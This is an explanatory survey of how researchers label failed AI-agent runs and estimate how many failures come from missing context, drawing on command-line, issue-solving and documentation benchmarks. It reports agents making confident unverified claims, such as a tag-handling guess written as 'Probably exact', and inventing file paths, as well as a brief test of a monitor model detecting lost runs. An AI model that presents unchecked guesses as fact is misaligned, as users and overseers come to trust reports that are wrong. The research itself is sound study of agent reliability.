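# Why AI agents fail: labelled failure records and the share caused by missing context

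## What is an agent trajectory, and how is its failure labelled?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). Agents write software, handle customer requests and search the web, and they often fail. Researchers read the records of failed runs and label each one with a cause from a fixed list, known as a failure taxonomy. The cause might be that the agent misread a result or never had a fact it needed. Counts of these labels supply much of the evidence on why agents fail. They are also evidence of how many failures come from missing context. In the narrow sense, missing context is a needed fact that was neither in the agent's input nor obtainable during the run.

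### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or run a command. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for newcomers, the model can only output a request to use a tool, and a program around it has to carry out the call and return the result. That program, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, instructions and memory, and controls when the run stops. Some developers use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, and call the loop that runs the model and its tools a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, uses the two words to mean the same thing.

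A trajectory is the full record of one run: the agent's messages, reasoning and actions, and the results it received. It is distinct from the run's outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked. That message is part of the trajectory, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of checking outcomes. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at the command line, has 240 tasks, each with a written instruction, an isolated computing environment and a set of automatic tests. A run passes if the final state of the environment satisfies the tests, and intermediate steps earn no credit. "Failed" therefore means "did not pass the tests", and sometimes the task itself is at fault. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where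 to save it, while the tests look for it in one particular place, so an agent can follow the instruction fully and still fail.

### One failed run, step by step

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs from seven models and three scaffolds. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5, using the Terminus2 scaffold, had to build a website inside a git repository, which is a folder where the program Git tracks versions of files.

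At step 2 the agent tried to find the repository and move into it. It ran one command line that searched for git's hidden folder, took the folder above it and changed to that folder with "cd". The line printed nothing, as a successful "cd" does, so the output didn't show whether the move had worked. The agent had not moved into the repository and was working in a folder called /app. Judging by ordinary shell behaviour, this can happen if the search finds nothing, because the line then changes to the current folder and reports no error.

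At step 6 the agent checked the current git branch and tried to create a new one. The published extract again shows no output, oddly, since git normally returns an error when used outside a repository. In steps 7 to 22 the agent wrote every page of the site into /app without an error. At step 23 it tried to add the finished files to the repository, and git reported that there was no repository there.

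The message at step 23 is the symptom, or the visible failure. Zhao and colleagues place the decisive error at step 2, where the "cd" failed. A decisive error is the step that, judged afterwards, determined that the run would fail. It need not be the first mistake. They also mark step 6 as the point where the run became "unrecoverable", which means only that they saw no recovery after it. Nothing in git's message ruled out copying the pages to the right place.

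The cause is the reason for the decisive error. Zhao and colleagues use the run to illustrate timing and do not print its cause label, and annotators could disagree about which label in their taxonomy fits. It could be "false premise", an unverified assumption about the task or environment, because the agent carried on as if it were inside the repository. It could also be "premature action", which covers acting before basic verification, because one short command would have printed the agent's location. A third possibility is "knowledge gap", because the agent wrote a line that has no effect when its search finds nothing, and did not allow for that.

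All three labels can apply to the same line of the same record, but they fall on different sides of the taxonomy's main divide. False premises and premature actions count as misuse of available information, while a knowledge gap counts as missing competence. The remedies also differ, since the agent would need to make a habit of checking its location in the first case and learn shell commands in the second.

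Researchers use rules to narrow down which failure to label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling the first upstream failure that materially changed the available path to success, though its author says the evidence for this procedure is limited. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. These rules can pick different steps. In one run that Barke and colleagues took from an older dataset, the original label marked a failure that the agents had worked around by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The agents did not recover from a later failure, an invented file path, so Barke and colleagues moved the label there.

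Late symptoms can also mislead a labeller. In another of their examples, the agent in charge of a team wrongly assumed a PDF had been downloaded and planned around it. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked an action. The automatic diagnosis identified the filter as the cause, while the human label was "invention of new information".

### How researchers build a taxonomy

Most of these taxonomies follow grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from their material instead of starting with a checklist. Barke and colleagues describe the procedure in the most detail. Three annotators read failed runs from a simulated retail help desk, a system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services, and a team of agents that works with web pages and files. Wherever an agent stopped making progress toward a correct outcome, they noted the step, a short concrete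 description and a reason. This stage is called open coding, and the descriptions are open codes. For the git run, an open code might read "took silence after cd for success".

The annotators then compared new codes with old ones, reused them where they could and merged related codes into broader categories. For example, "Took silence after cd for success" might be grouped with other misreadings under "misinterpretation of tool output". They continued until further runs revealed no new kinds of failure, a point known as saturation. Then they froze the definitions, went back over the earlier runs and labelled the remaining ones with the final list of nine categories. Only after the freeze did they add 45 runs from other datasets, to check that the categories worked on unfamiliar material. Labelling all 170 runs took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes a run.

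Other studies draft their categories from a sample of runs. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) examines agents that operate phone apps. Its two annotators labelled runs from 150 tasks without preset categories, then refined the resulting categories on another 450. They also read successful runs, which let them see errors that an agent made and then repaired. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) based its first codebook on 50 of 1,062 runs.

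A sample of 50 runs may be enough to find the main categories of failure, but not every specific kind. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this on 3,211 failed runs, labelled with 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 fine-grained labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad and narrower category, but on average only 80.8% of the fine-grained labels, compared with 95.4% in samples of 500. The labels slowest to appear included misread tool output and poor information sharing, which both matter when counting failures of information. The test only measures how soon existing labels appear in a sample, which is easier than noticing and naming a new kind of failure.

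Careful readings of the same benchmarks can produce different lists of failure categories. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compares categories from an automated version of grounded theory with a list made by human experts for the same three benchmarks. The automated categories covered at least 70% of the human ones on each benchmark. But where the experts attributed failures to faults in the agent's internal modules, the automated categories described what the agent visibly did. The researchers take the overlap as mutual confirmation, which is reasonable as evidence that the failures exist. The overlap doesn't help much in estimating what share of failures each cause accounts for, because a percentage of "memory" failures has no obvious counterpart in a list of behaviours.

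Reading runs is slow, so many teams have a language model, called an LLM judge, assign some of the labels. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts developed the taxonomy by hand, an LLM judge applied it to 800 runs, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones. Zhao and colleagues had a model draft each annotation, but two people reviewed the whole run and decided every final label.

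Written rules settle many of the doubtful cases, and they affect how many failures are counted in each category. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work together, labels a failure as coordination only if the agents' conversation contains explicit evidence of a breakdown. If the evidence is only in the code or an error message, the failure is labelled as implementation. This is a sensible way to limit guessing, but it also means that coordination breakdowns that left no trace in the conversation are counted as implementation failures.

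### One label or several

A single-label scheme gives each failed run exactly one cause, so the shares add up to 100%, as they do for the nine causes in Zhao and colleagues' taxonomy. It leaves any other failures in the run uncounted. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs of one system, nearly seven per run, and then gave each run one category for its critical step.

A multi-label scheme records every category that applies. Suppose that ten runs fail, and annotators find a wrong assumption in six, a missing check in five and a misread result in four. The shares are 60%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 150% because some runs have more than one label. The 40% means that misread results were present in 40% of the failed runs, not that they caused 40% of the failures. Dividing by the 15 labels instead of the 10 runs would lower the share for misread results to 27%. If the annotators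 had to name one main cause per run, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

A failure mode can appear in a run without causing it to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes designed for multi-agent systems, to both successful and failed runs. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, "step repetition" appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. The researchers suggest that some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) records both cause and presence by giving each failed run one primary MAST label and secondary labels for any other failure modes it contained.

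### Measuring agreement between annotators

If three people can defend three causes for one run, a study needs to report how often its annotators chose the same one. The plain percentage of matching labels flatters them, since two people who guessed would sometimes match too. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

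A kappa of 1 means the annotators agree perfectly, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

In a hypothetical example, two annotators decide whether the label "missing context", in the narrow sense, applies to each of 100 failed runs. Each applies it to 20 runs, and they agree on 84 of the 100. By chance, both would apply it to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of runs and neither would apply it to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. If each annotator applied the label to half the runs, chance agreement would fall to 0.50, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

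| | Label on 20% of runs | Label on 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators apply it | 12 runs | 42 runs |
| Only one applies it | 16 runs | 16 runs |
| Neither applies it | 72 runs | 42 runs |
| Observed agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The lower figure is justified because most of the agreement on the rarer label comes from runs where neither annotator saw missing context. Of the 20 runs where one annotator did see it, the other confirmed only 12, compared with 42 of 50 for the more common label.

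Kappa can understate agreement between annotators. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, points out that its correction for chance treats annotators as if they guessed on every item, independently of each other, which trained annotators do not do. She cites a laboratory comparison with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of only 0.555. She recommends reporting both percent agreement and kappa, and putting little confidence in results where kappa is below 0.60.

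Neither number measures whether a label is right. If a codebook had a rule that "false premise" applies whenever an agent takes silence for success, all three readers of the git run would agree on that label, but the case for "knowledge gap" would be as good as it was before.

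## Which failures count as missing context, and why does the share matter?

The share of failures that come from missing context is evidence in a wider disagreement about what AI agents lack. One view is that their main handicap is being unable to learn on the job, because they don't carry what they learn from one task at a workplace into later ones. If that is right, many of their failures should come from not knowing things a long-serving employee would know.

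### The dispute over learning on the job

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) is a widely read version of this view. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays for it. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, but was more bothered that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. A model can do some of this within a session. After Patel had rewritten its first few paragraphs of an essay, it began to suggest good ones, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

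Patel doesn't think written notes for the next session can fill the gap. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and bringing in a beginner who has read notes on what went wrong. No beginner would play well on the first try, however good the notes became.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the research institute AI2, disagreed two months later in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (Lambert, 2025). He accepts that human work takes "an immense amount of context", but he thinks models are starting to get it by other means. He says they infer context quickly, and he had found ChatGPT's memory feature much improved. He expects systems built on language models to learn continually, though not in the way people do, and thinks this requires continued scaling rather than a breakthrough. Much of this is a forecast,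 and he expected the effect to start to look "magical" with the models of the following 18 months, to early 2027.

In 2026 the two still disagreed about where the learning should happen. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *State of AI in 2026*, Lambert described a choice between updating a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and giving the model so much context that it appears to learn fast. He favoured the second, and added that many users never write down the background a model would need. Another guest, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, said updating the weights separately for each person would cost too much even for OpenAI.

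In August, Patel still maintained in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) that an AI can't do a whole job as well as a person if it carries only text files between sessions. But his own estimates give Raschka's point some support. If learning a company's knowledge requires updating all of a model's weights, a single user running a private copy might use the hardware at less than a hundredth of its usual efficiency, so large organisations would benefit first.

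Others are divided along similar lines. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, describes a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where humans are furthest ahead of AI. One technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old abilities. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, accepts this obstacle and argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously and so has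 an interest in the answer.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment under Patel's essay. He thought that something other than the inability to learn on the job held models back on most useful tasks. Agents at that time could not match what a human software engineer does in three hours, and he thought this was because they were bad agents or generally confused. He said Patel's podcast work might be an exception.

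Failure records can help test Greenblatt's objection. If few failures come from missing context, he is probably right about the recorded tasks. A large share would count against him, but it wouldn't decide between Patel and Lambert, who agree that work depends on context and disagree about how to supply it. Experiments that add the missing context to an agent's input are better evidence on how to supply it. The records are also likely to miss part of Patel's complaint, because an annotator can notice that an agent lacked a fact but may not trace a dull clip to the agent's poor sense of what makes a good one.

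### What context is worth to human programmers

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) briefly reports a comparison of people with and without local knowledge. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed both groups on five recent issues (requests for a fix or change) from one of its own code repositories. Outside contractors who didn't know the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers.

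At that ratio, an issue that takes a maintainer 10 minutes would take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours. The ratio also affects how to read a time horizon, since one hour in contractor time would be 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* points out that the AI agents' results on these issues fitted METR's main findings only when measured against the contractors' times.

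Five issues from one repository can't support a precise figure, and context may not explain the whole gap. METR (2026) lists as a limitation of the measure that top engineers would be faster than its contractors, so the maintainers may be faster partly because they are more skilled. The ratio should also shrink on longer jobs, because a contractor who spends a month on one project learns much of the code along the way, while one doing a ten-minute fix can spend nearly all of that time finding where things are.

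Another problem with applying the ratio to agents is that it measures time, not failure. The contractors resolved the issues, so most of the facts they lacked at the start could be found. An agent can read code much faster than a person, and a search that takes a contractor an hour may take an agent very little time. The comparison is good evidence that local knowledge is valuable to people, but it doesn't show how often agents fail because they lack it.

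Many benchmarks would not show how often missing context causes failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained to be fair to both agents and humans, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. Failures on such tasks should rarely come from missing local facts, because the designers have tried to remove the need for such facts. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. None of these requires memory of earlier tasks, but such memory would hardly have helped on self-contained tasks.

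### Where was the missing fact?

Whether a failure counts as missing context depends on whether a missing fact caused it and, if so, where that fact was while the agent worked.

| Category | When a failure belongs there | Missing context? |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable information | The fact was neither in the agent's input nor obtainable during the run | Yes |
| Unsought information | The agent could have looked the fact up or asked for it, and didn't | Only in the broad sense |
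| Unused information | The fact was in the input, and the agent ignored, forgot or misread it | No |
| General knowledge gap | The agent lacked knowledge of a field, tool or API that is not specific to one workplace | No |
| Execution error | The agent had the knowledge it needed and did the work badly | No |
| Fault of the task or environment | The instructions, test or surrounding system prevented correct work from passing | No |

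Patel gives an example of unavailable information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses a long session into a summary to keep working. He found that it would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. That reason was unavailable if no code comment or saved log recorded it and nobody was there to ask. Learning on the job would help most directly here, because the agent would remember the reason. But it can only supply facts that have come up before, so even an agent with the experience of a ten-year employee wouldn't know what a client decided this morning.

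The failed git run described earlier is a case of unsought information if it failed mainly because the agent did not know which folder it was in, which it could have checked. Remembering the folder from the last task would not have helped, since the folder can change from run to run. The agent needed a habit of checking, which experience might teach it, though that is less certain than remembering a fact. Other unsought facts, such as where a team keeps its tests, change less often, and an agent that had learned one would no longer need to look it up.

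When an agent fails to use information it already has, a better memory could even make things worse. Suppose a help-desk agent's instructions rule out refunds on sale items, and forty messages later it refunds one. Adding more stored facts to its input would give it more to overlook. Correction might work, as it does with the human editor in Lambert's example, who doesn't repeat a mistake after hearing about it. But if the correction reaches the agent only as another line of text, the agent can ignore that line too. Patel's doubts about notes apply more strongly here than they do to plain facts.

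An agent that prepares US tax returns would have a general knowledge gap if, for example, it didn't know that businesses can generally deduct only half the cost of a business meal. It could learn this at work, but the rule is the same at every firm, so its developers could teach it once, before anyone uses it. AI companies already do a lot of this kind of training. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort would make little sense if AI that learns like a human were close.

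*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a run that could fall into any of three categories, depending on which step is treated as decisive. A web-browsing agent, part of a team, kept clicking the same page and getting the same view, even after the coordinating agent had refined its instructions. This was an execution error. The run then stopped because of a fault of the environment, when a content filter caused an error in the coordinating agent's request to its model. An agent might learn to break out of such a loop with practice, but practice would not repair the filter. The run's original annotators had marked a third event, at step 4, where the browsing agent returned a page of search results without extracting the details the task needed. That would count as unsought information.

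It can also be hard to tell a faulty task from unavailable information. In Anthropic's example, a task doesn't say where to save a script, and the agent has no way to find out. Which label fits depends on whether anyone at the workplace would have known the location. A company may have a folder where everyone saves scripts, which a new employee would learn about within days and an agent could learn about too. But if the location appears only in a benchmark's hidden test, the task is at fault, because the test will reject correct work however much experience the agent has.

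### "Insufficient context" and "context miss"

Published taxonomies don't always divide failures this way, even when their labels sound similar. Bi and colleagues built AgentScope, a tool that diagnoses failed runs using ten types of failure. Each type has a formal condition, and a language model checks whether the run meets it.

The label "insufficient context" applies only when the agent explicitly claims that necessary information is missing and that information is absent from all the earlier parts of the record that the tool checks. "Context miss" covers cases where the agent claims that information is missing although the record contains it, or reaches a definite conclusion without citing evidence from the record.

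Despite its name, "insufficient context" includes some failures that aren't missing context in the narrow sense and leaves out others that are. Information can be absent from the record but easy to obtain. If an agent complains that it doesn't know where a file is but never searches for it, the information is unsought rather than unavailable. The label also leaves out the case where Claude Code undid an optimisation. The reason for the optimisation was unavailable, but an agent that doesn't know there was a reason won't report one missing, so the first condition fails.

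That second kind of case affects the count because an agent that lacks a fact may well guess. Bi and colleagues reserve the label "context miss" for agents that mishandled context "rather than merely lacking it", and their description of the label covers confident guesses made without evidence. Their formula is narrower and applies only to steps where the agent has claimed that something is missing. Read strictly, it would leave a silent guess with neither label. Failing to ask about an ambiguous request is classed as "wrong context", together with invented facts.

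The researchers created the study's 303 failed runs by inserting failures into successful runs, spread roughly evenly over the ten types, so the dataset can't show how common any of these failures are. It does suggest how hard the types are to tell apart. With GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, AgentScope identified the inserted type correctly in 42% to 46% of runs, compared with 18% to 21% for a model that read the whole run with the list of types in its prompt.

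## Why do coding agents fail on benchmark tasks?

Estimates of how common each cause of failure is must come from runs that failed on their own. Zhao and colleagues have the largest labelled collection for command-line agents, which includes the failed git run. Other researchers have studied agents that fix bugs, add features or write documentation in existing software projects. The studies use different categories, which explains much of the agreement and disagreement between their results.

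### Failures at the command line

Zhao and colleagues compared 21 systems on the same Terminal-Bench tasks, pairing each of seven models with three scaffolds. Three of the models, all from 2025, are closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), and four have open weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Of 3,843 completed runs, they kept those on the 89 tasks that had results from every system. That left 1,794 usable runs, of which 610 passed and 1,184 failed. The systems' pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%.

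The researchers excluded another 1,197 runs that had crashed or stopped early, mostly because of infrastructure problems. Excluding them makes sense in a study of agent behaviour, but it probably lowers the share of failures attributed to the environment.

Annotators marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the step after which they saw no recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point of no recovery by about step 12, and a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error often came in roughly the first quarter of the run.

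Agents had a median of one step to repair the decisive error before the point of no recovery, although the median positions of those two points are about five steps apart. There was no gap between them in 39% of the runs, while in 239 runs the gap was longer than ten steps.

A second model that monitors the run doesn't help much. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. Given only the task's name, it identified 18.2% of the lost runs. Given the task's main requirements as well, it identified 28.8%. Detection improved most where the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%, and rose from 15% to 32% for false premises. Many of these runs look fine to an observer who doesn't know the task's requirements.

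Each failed run has one cause, which applies to its decisive error:

| Group | Cause | What the agent did or met | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | Acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | Ignored or forgot an explicit requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | Misinterpreted a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
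| | Ignored signal | Carried on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | Acted before basic verification | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the field, tool or API | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | Chose a reasonable strategy and carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Met an external obstacle | 8.8% |
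| | Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

The epistemic share ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in the OpenHands scaffold to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. The same Claude model had a share of 57% in OpenHands, so the program around a model can change the share by more than 20 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues report that epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 systems. For Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands, this is possible only if the environment caused at least 12% of failures, which is more than the overall average.

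*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against treating such a distribution of failures as a base rate for frontier coding agents, because it also reflects the study's tasks, tools and permissions. The author learned this from his own records, where an early version of his taxonomy left out the failure modes that turned out to be the most common.

### Did the agents already have the information?

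Zhao and colleagues define an error as epistemic when the information needed to avoid it was already available and the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. From the 57.9% they conclude that coding agents fail more often because they misuse available information than because they are incapable of the task. But "available" can mean either that the information was in the agent's input or that the agent would have had to look for it in the environment.

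Specification neglect, output misreading and ignored signals, which together account for 23.4% of failed runs, clearly involve facts that the agent had in its input but didn't use. False premise and premature action account for another 34.4%, but their definitions only require that the agent didn't verify something. The agent may never have looked, or it may have had the evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion.

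In the study's main example of a false premise, the agent had the evidence but misread it. The agent, which ran on Gemini, had to set up a shared folder at /srv/shared. It began its command with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, and got an error that sudo couldn't be found. The error meant only that sudo wasn't installed, but the agent took it to mean that it lacked permission, and eventually built the folder in the wrong place.

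Its record contained good evidence against this. The agent's next command was to create the folder without sudo and, if that worked, to add a user group with sudo. The only error was about sudo, which the shell would normally reach only after creating the folder. The final check also showed the misplaced folder under /root, the administrator's home folder, so the agent probably already had administrator rights. "Output misreading" would also have been a reasonable label for this run.

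The git run, by contrast, failed because the agent hadn't looked up a fact it needed. If annotators also labelled that a false premise, the label would cover both information the agent had but didn't use and information it never looked for.

If misuse includes only the causes where the agent certainly had the fact, it accounts for 23.4% of failures, compared with 32.8% for competence. For misuse to exceed competence, more than about 27% of the false premises and premature actions would have to involve facts already in the input, and the published labels don't show whether they did. The 57.9% figure is consistent with the broader claim that agents could usually have avoided the error with information they had or could get.

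A taxonomy can distinguish these cases. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about a codebase, labels three problems separately. In a "retrieval miss", the agent searches at length but never finds the right file. In "insufficient grounding", it answers confidently after little or no reading. In "evidence misinterpreted", it reads the right file but misreports the contents. Annotators don't have to guess which files the agent opened, because the record lists them.

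### Mistaken beliefs about existing code

Agents that work on an existing software project have far more to read than most command-line agents, and more chances to misunderstand it. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined failures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. The benchmark runs the project's tests on the patched code.

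The researchers sampled 150 issues on which at least one of three tools had failed, and found 342 separate failures. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. One tool, Agentless, takes the model through a fixed series of steps. In 51.3% of its failed issues, it went wrong while locating the code to change. The other two tools were agents that chose their own steps. About half of their failed issues included errors in testing and revising the patch, and Agentless doesn't have that phase.

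Annotators also recorded why each failure occurred. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute about 65% of cases to flawed reasoning, 25% to knowledge deficiency and 10% to friction with the environment. They write that most failures don't simply result from insufficient context or missing information.

However, the researchers' "flawed reasoning" category includes some failures to look things up. One issue described a bug in the "verbose" option of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The agent searched for "verbose" and edited a file that described the program's options, but the bug was in three other files that processed command-line arguments. The researchers count this kind of keyword matching as a reasoning error. It is also a case of unsought information, because the agent could have traced how the program handled the option before editing anything.

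The "knowledge deficiency" category covers both missing knowledge of a particular codebase and outdated knowledge of a field. It includes cases where an agent updates one part of a program but overlooks another part that depends on it, even though the agent could have read that code. In another failure in this category, an agent had to pass security settings from Django, a web framework, to psql, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. The agent supplied them as command-line arguments, but psql reads them from environment variables.

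The researchers then added a second agent to review the first one's plans, and tried again on 108 issues that the original agent had failed. The pair solved 24 of them, including the psql task, where the reviewer pointed out the need for environment variables. Both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model could produce the fact that the first agent had seemed to lack. A failure can therefore be labelled a "knowledge gap" even when the model has learned the relevant fact but the agent didn't apply it in that run.

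*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach and checked the claims in agents' reasoning. The study ran each of four open-weight models, released between December 2025 and September 2026, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks. These models make their chain of thought visible, which is the reasoning text they write before each action. GPT-5.6-Luna extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the 400 runs, such as claims about what a function returns or what the task requires. An agent using the same model then compared each claim with the task statement, the original code and library documentation.

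It found that 11.2% of the claims were false. After accounting for false alarms found in a manual check, the researchers estimated that at least 9.6% were false. About one in nine of the confirmed false claims referred to the wrong object or one that didn't exist. Over half named the right function, field or file but misstated what it did or had to do.

False claims were nearly as common in successful runs as in failed ones, with 96.7% of successful runs containing at least one. Often the agent corrected itself later, or the patch didn't depend on the claim. So for each of the 188 failed patches, the researchers wrote the changes that would make it correct, then searched the agent's reasoning for false claims connected with the defects. They found at least one in 127 runs (67.6%), and 182 in all.

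| What the claim was about | Share of all claims | Share that were false | Share of the 182 claims behind defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | 37.9% |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 33.5% |
| Whether a proposed fix would work | 22.0% | 14.7% | 27.5% |
| What the existing code lacks | 2.3% | Over 10% | 1.1% |

In one run, an agent working on the forum software NodeBB had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It guessed that tags were case-sensitive, writing "Probably exact", although it had the code and could have checked. NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals.

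Wang and colleagues tested whether the claims had caused the defects by replaying each failed run until just before submission and sending the agent a message correcting one claim. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 replays, usually with a small edit. However, only 21 of these corrections made the whole task pass, and correcting all the claims in each run at once made only 22 of the 188 failed runs pass. Many patches had other defects, and sometimes the tests didn't cover the behaviour the agent had repaired.

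The replays are better evidence of a cause than a label alone, because changing the belief changed the patch. But the researchers could see a corrected patch when they chose the claims, and they describe no comparison with a message that only asked the agent to check its work again. Some agents might have found the defect without being told where their reasoning was wrong.

In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Some of these runs failed because of execution errors. In one, the agent wrote a patch file by hand and declared 77 lines for a section that had 81, which cut off the end of the new file and broke the program.

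The method can't detect wrong guesses about information that was unavailable. It counts a claim as false only if the task, the code or the documentation contradicts it, so every claim it counts as false concerns something the agent had been told or someone could look up. If an agent guessed wrongly about a convention that only the project's maintainers knew, its claim would be among the 7.1% of claims that the checking agent could neither confirm nor refute.

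### Stopping before the evidence is complete

The NodeBB agent recognised that it was unsure and carried on anyway. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in agents that write documentation for software users. Its benchmark has 292 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the agent receives the project and either a code change or a report of missing documentation. It must decide whether the documentation needs an update and, if so, write one. The best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100 on a held-out set of tasks. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Promptless, which builds documentation agents.

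The researchers audited 1,267 patches, almost all of which had some material defect. The most common was leaving out a step or decision that the reader needed to finish a task (45.5%), followed by technical inaccuracies (36.6%). Then they looked for causes in the trajectories, and a patch could have several:

| Cause in the trajectory | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Explained the interface without examining how people use it | 36.0% |
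| Missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption | 33.1% |
| Stopped searching after the first suitable page to edit | 30.1% |
| Read relevant evidence but didn't keep track of everything the patch had to cover | 27.5% |
| Settled too early on a narrow interpretation of the task | 27.3% |
| Overgeneralised or misread partial evidence | 26.3% |
| Found the correct fact, then dropped or contradicted it | 6.4% |
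| Trusted the wrong source | 5.7% |

The remaining causes each applied to fewer than 4% of patches. They included losing track of requirements during a long run (0.6%) and missing relevant history, such as an earlier design decision (0.4%).

In most failures labelled missing decisive evidence (33.1%), the agent didn't look for the information it needed. It found related material but stopped before reaching the code, test or specification that would have settled the question. Agents that overgeneralise usually have the information but don't use it properly. One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers, used a new method by default for both installations and upgrades. But software installed with version 3 keeps the old method unless the user switches, as the agent correctly explained later in the same patch.

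The most common cause is harder to classify. An agent that describes a setting without explaining when anyone would need it may have been careless, but Liu, Silva and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have lacked context about how people use the software. That knowledge is often missing from the code, though a technical writer might get it from years of reading users' questions. The study doesn't estimate how much of the 36.0% is due to missing context.

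The study includes a partial check for missing facts. The agents had no internet access, so the researchers reviewed 683 runs on tasks where nobody had produced an acceptable patch, looking for blocked attempts to go online. They found 73 runs with such attempts, but only 10 of those runs (1.5% of the 683) involved a search for outside evidence that a correct patch required. That is a minimum for the number of runs missing a necessary fact, because an agent that guessed instead would not have tried to go online.

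*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) also has labels for incomplete searching and coverage. It assigns each of 263 final failures to the earliest mistake for which the record has evidence. The causes include not finding the relevant code, writing a feature but not connecting it to the part of the program that people use, and omitting behaviour the agent had been told about. In all three, the information the agent needed was in the project or in its instructions.

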